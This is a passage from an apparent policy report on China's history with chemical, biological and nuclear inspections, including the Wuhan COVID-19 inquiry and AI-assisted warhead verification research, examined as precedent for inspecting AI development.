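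For chemical weapons inspections, China has built much of what a state would need to host AI inspectors, including licences, company reporting and local officials who are used to escorting foreigners. The ministry in charge also oversees China's electronics and software industries. One of its vice ministers opened a workshop on AI and chemical safety in Hangzhou in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). The workshop was about using AI to help carry out the chemical weapons treaty, not about inspecting AI.

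### China's proposals for changing the inspections

China also made some practical concessions during the pandemic. It let inspectors work there for two weeks in a row, opened five temporary points of entry and admitted teams during public holidays. These steps helped the OPCW catch up after industry inspections worldwide fell from 241 in 2019 to 80 in 2021.

At the same time, China has argued for years that inspectors should concentrate on other places. China's *Position Paper* (2008) says that ordinary organic chemical plants pose the lowest risk and that any change in how the OPCW selects them needs consensus, which would give every member, including China, a veto. Some Western governments have replied that certain of these plants deserve more attention because flexible modern equipment can switch quickly from one chemical to another.

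In 2023 China asked for fewer repeat inspections of one group of Schedule 2 plants. Many of them make newer flame retardants, and the group had grown to 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. China argued that these products are now ordinary commercial goods.

It also warned of a "tipping point". The OPCW gives priority to ordinary plants it has never visited. As it inspects those in smaller countries, more of its inspections will fall on the countries that still have many unvisited plants, and China has more plants than any other country. China proposed that the OPCW treat a plant as unvisited again once enough years had passed since its first inspection, which would send some inspectors back to countries already covered.

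These proposals would reduce China's burden, but they have some basis. China has 28% of the sites, so it has an interest in how the OPCW spreads its visits, and the flame retardant plants take up time that inspectors could spend elsewhere. China has pursued the changes through review conferences and has continued to host inspections in the meantime. The number of inspections will probably rise anyway, because members have agreed to return to 241 a year in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*.

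### The weapons Japan abandoned

Japanese forces used chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and buried or dumped many of them as they faced defeat. According to the Chinese white paper, the abandoned weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. The convention requires a country that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory to supply the money, experts and equipment to destroy them. China agreed to let Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese soil, and the two governments signed memorandums on the work in 1999 and 2012.

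Japan's original deadline for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China was 2007. It has missed four deadlines, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry complained in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026* (2026). The current plan runs until 2027, and Shen warned in March 2026 that Japan might miss that deadline too.

Destruction of the weapons has sped up. China reported 65,903 items destroyed as of the end of March 2023, and the OPCW reported 118,620 as of the end of 2024, the year with the highest annual rate so far. That was about 77% of the roughly 153,700 items that China and Japan had declared. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the number of discovered weapons at about 400,000, of which workers had recovered only around 130,000 by October 2024. The 400,000 figure probably includes weapons still in the ground. Japan could therefore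 still be years from finishing, even with rapid progress on the declared items.

OPCW inspectors check the storage and destruction sites and hold regular talks with both governments. Members of the OPCW's Executive Council also tour the sites. In September 2024 they spent five days in China with the director-general, according to the OPCW (2024). China wants more of this oversight. Shen asked for "strengthened actions in monitoring and verification", and the white paper makes a similar request.

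China has good reason to ask for these inspections, because they document what Japan has failed to do. They are therefore weak evidence that China is willing to let others check its own behaviour. They have still given Chinese officials useful practice, because they require China to admit foreign teams to many places, often with considerable trouble.

### American suspicions and the inspection nobody has requested

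The US Senate made yearly reports on other countries' compliance a condition of joining the convention. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department said in 2025 that China appeared to be violating the convention through research on toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents". These agents are drugs, such as powerful sedatives, that could disable or kill people if released into the air. In earlier reports, the United States also doubted that China had declared the full extent of its old weapons programme.

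China generally responds that it has always opposed research on chemical weapons and that every inspection has confirmed its compliance. Those inspections do not answer the American charge, because routine inspectors visit declared sites, mostly factories, while the suspected research would need only a laboratory and small quantities of chemicals. Most of the drugs in question are not on the treaty's schedules, so a laboratory would not normally have to declare them. The treaty also allows research for medicine and for protection against attack, which can look just like research for a weapon. China has given the OPCW information about its protective programme every year since 2002, but outsiders cannot see that information. They cannot judge the American case either, because the State Department has published little of its evidence.

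Inspectors could look inside such a laboratory during a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one, in China or elsewhere. The OPCW reported none for 2024, though its inspectors still train for them.

The United States has several likely reasons for not requesting an inspection in China. It would have to reveal some of its intelligence. Inspectors might find a laboratory full of suspicious drugs and still be unable to say what they were for. If they found nothing, China would have another grievance like the *Yinhe*, and it could respond by requesting an inspection of an American military laboratory. The 1998 act that implements the convention in American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exemption. If the United States refused an inspection on those grounds, China would have an excuse to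 refuse one too.

Nobody knows whether China would open a suspected laboratory within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival, as the treaty requires. The closest precedent is the *Yinhe* incident, which took place before the treaty's rules applied. China refused and bargained for several weeks, and agreed to a search only when a third country took charge.

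## Biological weapons verification and the search for the origin of COVID-19

The Biological Weapons Convention binds every member equally, as the chemical weapons treaty does, but it has no inspectors. China's record on biological inspection is therefore mostly what it asked for in two long negotiations, one in the 1990s and one that began after 2022. The closest practical test came in 2021, when the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted records and laboratory access in Wuhan to find out where COVID-19 came from.

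### Why the treaty has no inspectors

Governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) around 1970, when many soldiers thought germs too unpredictable to be useful in war and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its soil. They settled for a complaints procedure, under which a member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. China joined in November 1984, and its veto on the Council makes an investigation of China very unlikely. A Chinese-language paper for the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) called this procedure the best way to deal with violations.

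Biology is also harder to inspect than uranium or chemicals. The accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on is difficult with living organisms because they reproduce and die, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), analyst Richard Guthrie's reports from the talks. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from one small vial and destroy it just as quickly. Most of the equipment also has ordinary uses. For example, a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

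The Biological Weapons Convention bans purposes instead of listing substances. Members may hold germs and toxins only in types and quantities that suit a peaceful use. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the ban therefore covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, but inspectors would have to judge what a laboratory meant to do with its samples. Drug companies also worry that an inspector could carry away a microbial strain on a swab, since a strain can be a company's most valuable property.

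After the Cold War it emerged that some members of the treaty, including the Soviet Union, had run secret weapons programmes. Government experts then studied 21 possible checks and reported in September 1993 that some of them would strengthen the treaty. The United States had agreed to the study as a compromise, because it doubted that anyone could verify the ban. In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to write a binding protocol, and serious negotiations began in January 1995.

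### What China wanted from the protocol

China took part in the talks throughout. In 1995 it submitted a list of biological agents and toxins, according to a document index from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Such a list would give inspectors specific agents and toxins to look for, though it could miss new ones. In March 1997 China submitted *Specific measures to strengthen implementation of article 10 of the BTWC* (1997). Article 10 promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and securing this exchange became one of China's main interests in the talks.

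By early 2001 the group's draft contained about 1,400 brackets marking disputed wording. On 30 March its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a 210-page compromise. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes how governments received it. The table compares the compromise with China's position on four disputed subjects.

| Subject | Tóth's text | China's position | Likely effect of China's position |
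|---|---|---|---|
| Past weapons programmes | A general account going back to 1946 | Declarations going back to June 1925 | Wider declarations, which would cover Japan's wartime programme |
| Sites a state had failed to declare | The accused state chooses between consultation and a procedure that could end in a compulsory visit | Consultation | Weaker checks |
| Exports | National controls, some reporting and consultation | A common control list, declarations of sales and refusals, and an end to separate export-control groups | More reporting, but less freedom to refuse a sale |
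| Entry into force | 65 ratifications, spread across regions | Ratification by more than half the members, including Britain, Russia and the United States | Probably a later start, but no protocol without Washington |

The procedure for compulsory visits proposed by Tóth, the chairman, was slow. A state would have 30 days to give a written answer to a question about its declaration, and consultations would follow. If those failed, the head of the new organisation could suggest that the state invite inspectors. After another 21 days without an invitation, the matter would go to an executive council, which could order a visit by a two-thirds vote if it failed to reach consensus. China still objected to his proposals on these visits.

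The text also provided for visits to declared sites chosen at random. The host would decide how much the visitors saw, and their report could not mention what the host had refused to show them. Those terms would have suited almost any government with something to protect. The United States, like China, wanted protection, and had sought to limit what countries declared about their defences against biological weapons.

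Many Western governments wanted inspectors to investigate suspected violations unless the council voted to stop them, as under the chemical weapons treaty. Many developing countries wanted to require a vote in favour first. Tóth's compromise required a three-quarters vote to stop an investigation if a country reported a germ attack on its own territory, and a simple majority in favour to start an investigation of a suspicious laboratory. China called Tóth's treatment of these decisions, and of visits, declarations and exports, "one-sided".

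*Biological overview* (2008), a profile of China's policy reposted on a blog, attributes China's caution partly to fears that certain countries would keep demanding inspections of the same target and that inspectors would pass company secrets to competitors. China had also raised the first concern in the test ban talks.

### The argument over exports

China's most detailed demands concerned trade. It wanted to abolish the Australia Group, through which about 30 mostly Western countries informally coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. China and Iran thought the group was discriminatory and held back poorer countries. In its place China proposed one system for all members of the protocol, with end-user certificates (buyers' promises about how they will use the goods), free trade in biological goods between members and, as a general rule, no sales to countries outside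 the protocol. Its ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said states should abolish or amend any export controls that conflicted with the new system.

In November 2000 China had also co-sponsored an Iranian proposal for a panel to settle disputes over refused sales. *Pressure Mounts at Protocol Negotiations* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that governments would have had to follow the panel's recommendations or rulings. Britain and seven other countries replied that no international body should overturn a government's decision not to sell. Italy asked whether any sponsor would let outsiders overrule a refusal it had made for its own security.

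So China would have given an international body considerable power over export decisions, including its own, but it resisted letting such a body order visits to undeclared sites. That was a reasonable position for a country that expected to be refused technology more often than it refused others, but the protocol it wanted would have done little to detect violations.

China also bargained hard over the draft itself, though it may have been prepared to settle late, as it did on the test ban. Some forty countries supported Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the talks. On 4 May 2001, with fewer than 30 working days left, China and six others, among them Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, called for an immediate return to the old draft and its brackets. They said this would help the group finish on time, which was hard to believe because the brackets had been disappearing so slowly. But in the final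 week China joined informal consultations on the new text and submitted its own paper on exports. It also accepted a compromise that kept the old draft only as the "underlying basis" for negotiation.

### The American rejection in 2001

China never had to choose, because the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the proposed checks would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. Governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the whole negotiating format as well, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote Mahley's later complaint that many Western delegations had taken the chemical weapons treaty as their model, which he called an "albatross" around the talks.

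On 7 December 2001, the last day of the treaty's review conference, the United States also proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The Acronym Institute reported that the proposal angered other delegations and that the conference suspended its work. The mandate still formally exists, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the current talks do not replace it.

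China said it regretted the failure, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It has called for a binding protocol many times since. In a 2019 statement published by the ministry, China blamed "a certain State Party" for blocking a protocol while accusing other countries of violations. The complaint about American obstruction was fair, but American opposition also let China support inspections with little risk of being held to the details.

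### The working group since 2022

In December 2022 the members agreed to try again and set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. China submitted a paper on verification for the group's first full debate on it, in December 2023. BWPP's *Working Group discussions on compliance and verification* (2023) reports that during that debate one delegation, which it does not name, opposed routine inspections of industry, while others defended them.

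China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN committee that a verification mechanism was the most effective way to ensure compliance, and asked the working group to prepare for a return to negotiations (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). A month later, China's State Council Information Office called for a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism" and a new international agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. It added that China had nominated experts and laboratories for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which investigates reported use of chemical or biological weapons.

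Neither statement specified which sites inspectors could enter, how much warning they would give or who could send them. Shen said China welcomed concrete proposals from all sides. The statements show that China wants talks on verification, but not whether it would now accept the compulsory visits it resisted in 2001.

The United States seemed to change course on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the announcement unexpected. But according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper on the idea to the working group's December session.

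Thomas DiNanno, the official who later accused China of a nuclear test, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and that it might "possibly" support verification one day. None of these uses would give inspectors access to laboratories.

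The working group has made slow progress since then. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. By February 2026 the members had agreed that their 2027 review conference should set up another group, open to all of them, to discuss verification, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require members to destroy or convert them, while others wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including its promises of technical cooperation. They also disagreed about whether every check had to be legally binding, and American diplomats raised questions about this again in August.

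By the end of the August session, members had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report, including nearly all of the list of verification topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia, not China, as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process risked "imploding" if the members failed to agree. The members' last five days of talks begin on 7 December 2026, and even if they succeed, they will only have agreed to discuss inspection further.

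### Yearly reports and American accusations

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so members rely on confidence-building returns, which are yearly reports they have made a political commitment to submit. China's returns cover disease outbreaks, its highest-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine factories, relevant laws and scientific publications. It has filed them every year since the late 1980s, though its own documents give different starting years. The Foreign Ministry's page on the convention gives 1989, its non-proliferation page gives 1988, and a Chinese text reproduced by the Acronym Institute gives 1987.

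China has submitted these returns more steadily than its plutonium declarations, but no one checks them. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) distinguishes among the treaty's legal duties, its political commitments and purely voluntary measures, and describes verification as still missing from the regime.

In a report quoted in NTI's *China Biological Overview*, the United States alleged that China had run an offensive programme before joining the treaty in 1984, contrary to China's returns, and still kept "some elements" of one. The report linked possible weapons work to a military microbiology institute in Beijing, which China describes as a biodefence centre, and to a vaccine producer in Lanzhou.

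Around 2010 the US State Department reported that China was doing research with both civilian and military uses, but did not conclude that China had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Since 2020 it has said that it cannot tell whether China ever got rid of its old weapons programme, and that Chinese military research on toxins adds to its concerns.

China denies ever having had a biological weapons programme and says it has met all its obligations. It has also demanded that the United States explain its military laboratories, especially Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the laboratories it has supported abroad. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the public evidence. China did admit to a past chemical weapons programme, but under a treaty whose inspectors could check the factories. Either it had no biological programme to admit, or it saw less reason to admit one because there were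 no inspectors.

### The WHO mission to Wuhan

In May 2020 the WHO's members, including China, asked it to investigate the animal source of the COVID-19 virus and how the virus reached people. Under the terms the WHO and China settled that summer, Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and foreign experts would review the results with them and plan further work. The foreign experts had no right to choose sites or demand records.

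The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members were in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021, but spent the first two weeks in quarantine. They then visited hospitals, disease-control offices and the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. They also spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses.

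The main dispute was over patient records. Chinese investigators had identified 174 people who fell ill in December 2019, and the foreign experts asked for anonymous data on each of them. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said they received mostly summaries. Doctors may have looked for early cases mainly among people connected with the market. With individual records, the experts could have checked how the hospitals selected the patients and whether the outbreak only appeared to start at the market.

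China did some of the work the foreign experts wanted. Its investigators searched about 76,000 medical records from the autumn of 2019 and found 92 patients whose symptoms might fit COVID-19. They tested blood from 67 of them and found no antibodies, though antibodies could have faded after a year. Chinese scientists later tested stored blood donations, as the team had recommended, and reported no sign of infection in tens of thousands of samples from late 2019.

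The team's report, published in March 2021, rated spread through an intermediate animal as likely to very likely and a laboratory accident as "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that the laboratory theory needed more investigation and that the experts had struggled to get raw data. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that the Chinese members had agreed to mention the theory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

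### The refusal of a second phase

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase, with more work on the Wuhan markets and audits of laboratories in the area. China rejected the plan within a week. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said it defied science and that no one at the Wuhan institute had caught the virus. Chinese officials gave three main reasons:

- The joint report had already found a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, so the next phase should look at other countries.
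- Privacy law prevented foreign experts from copying patients' records or taking them abroad, although the team had been able to look at some of the data in Wuhan.
- The United States had turned the search into a political attack. President Biden had ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate the origin two months earlier.

The political complaint had some substance, since American politicians had been blaming China for the pandemic from the start. The privacy argument is less convincing as a reason to stop, because the experts had asked for anonymous records and could have studied them in China. China's 1988 agreement with the IAEA similarly allows sensitive reactor designs to be examined in China. The joint report did not justify closing the question of a laboratory origin either, since the team had not audited any laboratory.

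The WHO set up a new advisory group in October 2021, with a Chinese scientist among its members. It also failed to get the missing records. In early 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic data from swabs taken at the Huanan market three years earlier. Foreign scientists found raccoon dog DNA in some of the swabs that had tested positive for the virus, which showed that animals able to catch it had been there. The data disappeared from public view soon after they contacted the Chinese team, which released it again when it published its own study.

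The advisory group reported on 27 June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the necessary information. The WHO had asked for hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Western governments whose intelligence agencies suspected an accident had not given the group their underlying evidence either.

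China maintains that it shared the information it had, and the State Council Information Office cites the complete genome of the virus, which was essential for developing tests and vaccines. But a Shanghai laboratory published the first genome on 11 January 2020, before the government released one, and the authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

### A health inquiry is an imperfect guide to treaty inspection

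Chemical weapons inspectors have legal rights that China has accepted. The WHO's experts had no such rights in Wuhan, so they had to negotiate for everything they saw. China's refusals therefore broke no inspection agreement, and China may be more cooperative under one than those refusals suggest.

The stakes were also unusually high, because the WHO's experts were looking for the cause of a pandemic that had killed millions. An unfavourable finding could have led to demands for compensation and damaged the Chinese government at home. The experts' work was more like a challenge inspection than a routine one, and no other country was opening its laboratories in exchange.

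Other differences make the case look worse for China. China had publicly supported the search, and the WHO was asking about markets, hospitals and civilian research, which should be easier to open than a weapons laboratory. In the *Yinhe* affair, China agreed to a search once a neutral country took charge, but here it refused even though the WHO was already in charge.

The foreign experts got inside the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but they could learn little from a few hours there without the laboratory's records. An AI inspector in a data centre would have the same problem, so an agreement would need to specify in advance which logs the operator must keep and hand over.

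## Transparency about China's own nuclear arsenal

China has never let foreign inspectors check its nuclear weapons, and it does not publish how many it has. As a nuclear-weapon state, it breaks no rule by refusing. Its reasons are still relevant to AI inspection, because they show how it argues against inspecting something it considers vital to its defence.

### What China means by transparency

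China set out its position in its November 2025 white paper and its April 2026 report to the treaty's members. The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), called the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, but found it gave only limited insight into the reasons for China's large build-up.

In the April report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that each nuclear-weapon state should become more open voluntarily and gradually, as its own security allows. It warns that "inappropriate transparency" could undermine stability. The Chinese delegation (2026) told the treaty's review conference in May that there was no "one size fits all" answer.

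China also emphasizes its intentions over numbers. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and the State Council Information Office calls this policy "the most practical measure of transparency". But inspectors cannot verify a promise about the future, and a government could abandon it in a crisis. Other countries can look for clues in how China runs its forces, such as whether it keeps warheads apart from missiles, which a country that plans only to retaliate can do. China reports that it is improving its early warning and "rapid response", which could let it launch before an incoming attack lands. Such a launch would not necessarily break the promise, but the ability to carry it out makes the promise harder for other countries to judge.

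China's third principle is that governments should not develop verification measures "away from the specific treaties". This is partly common sense, since inspectors who count missiles need different access from inspectors who count warheads. But China also declines to negotiate a treaty limiting its own weapons, and the two positions together rule out any inspection of its arsenal for now.

China does show some of its nuclear program publicly. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time. In March 2026, it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in Chongqing, a military nuclear site that it abandoned when construction was 85% complete. Tourists have been visiting the plant since 2010. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes China as embracing transparency selectively and on its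 own terms, and both events fit that description.

### Why secrecy protects a small arsenal

Nuclear deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving a surprise attack to strike back. Suppose a country has 50 missiles, and an attacker can destroy 90% of those it locates. If the attacker finds 30, it destroys 27, and 23 survive. If inspections have revealed where all 50 are, only five survive.

Secrecy about the total number of missiles also helps deter an attack, because an attacker that has found 30 cannot tell whether five or 50 remain and so cannot be confident of escaping retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept inspections more easily because each had thousands of warheads, many on submarines that inspectors did not follow to sea.

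Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, judged that China was never likely to disclose detailed information about its nuclear arsenal. China has a military reason for secrecy even if it intends to keep every promise.

### A larger arsenal needs less secrecy

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia (reported in Vesti.az, 2026). The American and Russian totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI's estimate for China in 2020 was about 320, so the arsenal has nearly doubled in six years.

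In June 2026, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson responded to such claims by saying that China keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent, predictable* (2026). China does not say how many warheads that level allows, so nobody can test the statement.

The argument for secrecy weakens as the force grows. If the country in the example had 300 missiles and the attacker located every one, 30 would survive, which is more than the smaller force saved by hiding its missiles. China has also built many of its new launchers where others can see them. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts.

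China still has two reasonable replies. The first is that satellites can find a silo but cannot easily show whether it holds a missile. Inspectors could reveal this and so help an attacker choose its targets. The second is that the United States is planning a large missile defence system, the Golden Dome, which might intercept some of the missiles that survived an attack. If 30 missiles survived and the system stopped 20, China would have only ten left to retaliate with.

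These replies justify keeping inspectors away from mobile missiles better than they justify hiding the total number of warheads. An attacker could not use the total to locate weapons, and it matters less to an attacker who already faces hundreds of warheads. The United States has published the size of its stockpile in some years. Russia, like China, does not publish its total, and Britain stopped giving figures for its operational stockpile in 2021.

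The argument about location does not apply well to AI, because a large data centre cannot move and satellites can usually find it. But a government that believed it was behind in AI might still want to keep its rival unsure how far behind it is.

### The refusal of three-way talks

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, though none had taken place since 2020. President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that included China.

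China expressed concern about the treaty's expiry and urged Washington to consider the Russian offer. Newswav's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* reports that in May Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly criticised the United States over the expiry. China can support limits on the US and Russian arsenals without accepting any on its own.

China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way reduction talks. Its April report calls the idea "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" at this stage. On 16 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it impossible, according to ifeng's report of the press conference (2026). The same day, China's disarmament ambassador told a UN committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts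 to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

China wants the largest nuclear powers to make verifiable and legally binding cuts to their arsenals, so it accepts arsenal inspections in principle, as long as others go first. It promises to join multilateral talks "when conditions are ripe", but has not said publicly how far the others would have to cut.

The difference in size is an obstacle. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would leave China with about an eighth of the American total. Equal limits at China's present level would require the United States to give up almost 90% of its warheads. But the gap is no reason for China not to discuss smaller steps, such as exchanging data. Early in 2026 the United States gave China and Russia detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to an American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's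 *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

China and the United States met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 China put off a second round, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes the 2023 meeting as the last of its kind, although officials have since talked quietly about the alleged Chinese nuclear test. China's stated reason for the delay did not involve inspectors or military secrets, so talks on checking AI could stall in the same way even if negotiators carefully protected each side's secrets.

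On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing on limits or inspection. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable.

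There were two hints that China's position might be changing. Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the others make deep cuts first, and Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If that is accurate, China has said what it wants in return, and a cut of that size would still leave the United States far ahead. But only Trump has described the offer, and Mao had repeated the refusal five weeks before the summit. The five nuclear-weapon states have held a dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but the Arms Control Association sees no tangible arms-control results from it.

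### Launch notices and expert groups

China has accepted one binding form of military openness. Under a 2009 agreement, China and Russia notify each other before launching ballistic missiles and space rockets. In December 2020 they extended the agreement by ten years. China also notified the United States and other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though it describes such notices as voluntary.

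A launch notice stops another country from mistaking a test for an attack. It reveals little that a satellite would not detect minutes later, and nothing about how many missiles the launching country still has. China's launch notices are good evidence that it will share information when doing so reduces the risk of accidental war, so they are also a plausible model for warnings about AI accidents.

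China has taken part in both UN groups of government experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, and each produced an agreed report. China now supports another group of scientists and technical experts within the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the test ban talks, so China risks little by supporting discussions there.

China also supports a treaty to ban the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, with effective international verification. Verifying it would probably require giving inspectors access to enrichment and reprocessing plants that China now keeps closed to them. But China insists on negotiating the treaty in the same deadlocked conference. Unlike the other four nuclear-weapon states, it has not declared a halt to its own production.

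### Checking a warhead without revealing its design

Past treaties mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and attributed a number of warheads to each. Under a treaty that limited every warhead, inspectors would need to confirm that an object in a container was a warhead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes the paradox that inspectors must become confident that the object is genuine while learning nothing about it.

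Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, explain the two main approaches to verifying warheads. The attribute approach checks whether an object has agreed properties, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The template approach compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. Both usually need an information barrier, which is equipment that keeps its measurements secret and displays only a yes or no.

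Yan worked at both China's nuclear weapons laboratory and Princeton. In 2011 the Chinese laboratory completed a system that checks six attributes of a plutonium component behind an information barrier. It works much like one that American scientists showed to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000. Russia demonstrated its own system to a joint Russian and American audience in 2009, but Yan and Glaser describe China's research as independent.

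In April 2025 scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a method that uses AI. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, wanted to do without a reference warhead, because inspectors cannot be sure that it is genuine and it might leak secrets. Their method has six steps:

1. The host country declares data about its nuclear material. Both sides use the data to simulate many real and fake warhead components on a computer. One fake has uranium enriched to only 49% instead of 96%, and another lacks 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium.
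2. Both sides train a neural network to tell the real components from the fakes, then seal the program.
3. The host puts a plastic wall with 400 holes between the warhead and the detectors. It fills 60% of the holes with plastic rods, in a random pattern that it keeps secret.
4. Inspectors switch on a neutron source. Its neutrons split uranium atoms in the warhead, which release more neutrons. The wall scatters these and so hides the warhead's shape.
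5. A grid of 1,024 detectors counts the neutrons that get through. The detectors record neutrons as bubbles and contain no electronics, so they are hard to bug.
6. The sealed program reads the counts and answers "real" or "fake".

The method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a technique in cryptography for proving a statement without revealing anything else. Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door halfway round. Someone who claims to know the door's password walks in, and a checker then calls out which side to leave by. A bluffer has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, so the chance of passing 16 rounds is 1 in 65,536. Lyu and colleagues do not calculate the equivalent odds for a warhead.

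Lyu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and report no accuracy rate. It detects uranium, so a plutonium warhead would need a different check. Loose uranium also passes as a real warhead if it has the same mass and enrichment. The researchers count this as a success because it suggests that the program does not depend on the warhead's design. But a country could hand over lumps of uranium, claim credit for scrapping warheads and keep the warheads, though it would give up a bomb's worth of uranium each time.

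Foreign researchers have gone further with physical tests. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) demonstrated that a neutron imaging system could both confirm a match and detect a mismatch while protecting sensitive information about an object's shape.

The research has given some of China's weapons scientists practice with a problem that AI inspectors would also face. An AI developer might have to prove that a training run stayed within agreed limits without handing over the model, and the two sides might likewise have to build and seal the checking software together. The research is much weaker evidence that China would open its arsenal to inspection. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* reports that the scientists have yet to convince Chinese military leaders that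 the system would not leak secrets.

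## China's demands when other countries are inspected

China sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so it helps decide how the agency deals with other countries. It has had long disputes there over Iran's nuclear programme and Australia's planned nuclear submarines, and another with Japan over radioactive water from the Fukushima power plant. Iran is a partner of China, while Australia and Japan are American allies, so comparing these disputes can show whether China asks the same of friends and rivals.

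### Iran: inspectors but no pressure

Iran has promised not to build nuclear weapons and must put all its nuclear material under safeguards. In a 2015 deal endorsed by UN Security Council resolution 2231, it accepted extra inspections and limits on enriching uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian plants under IAEA safeguards in June 2025 and began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

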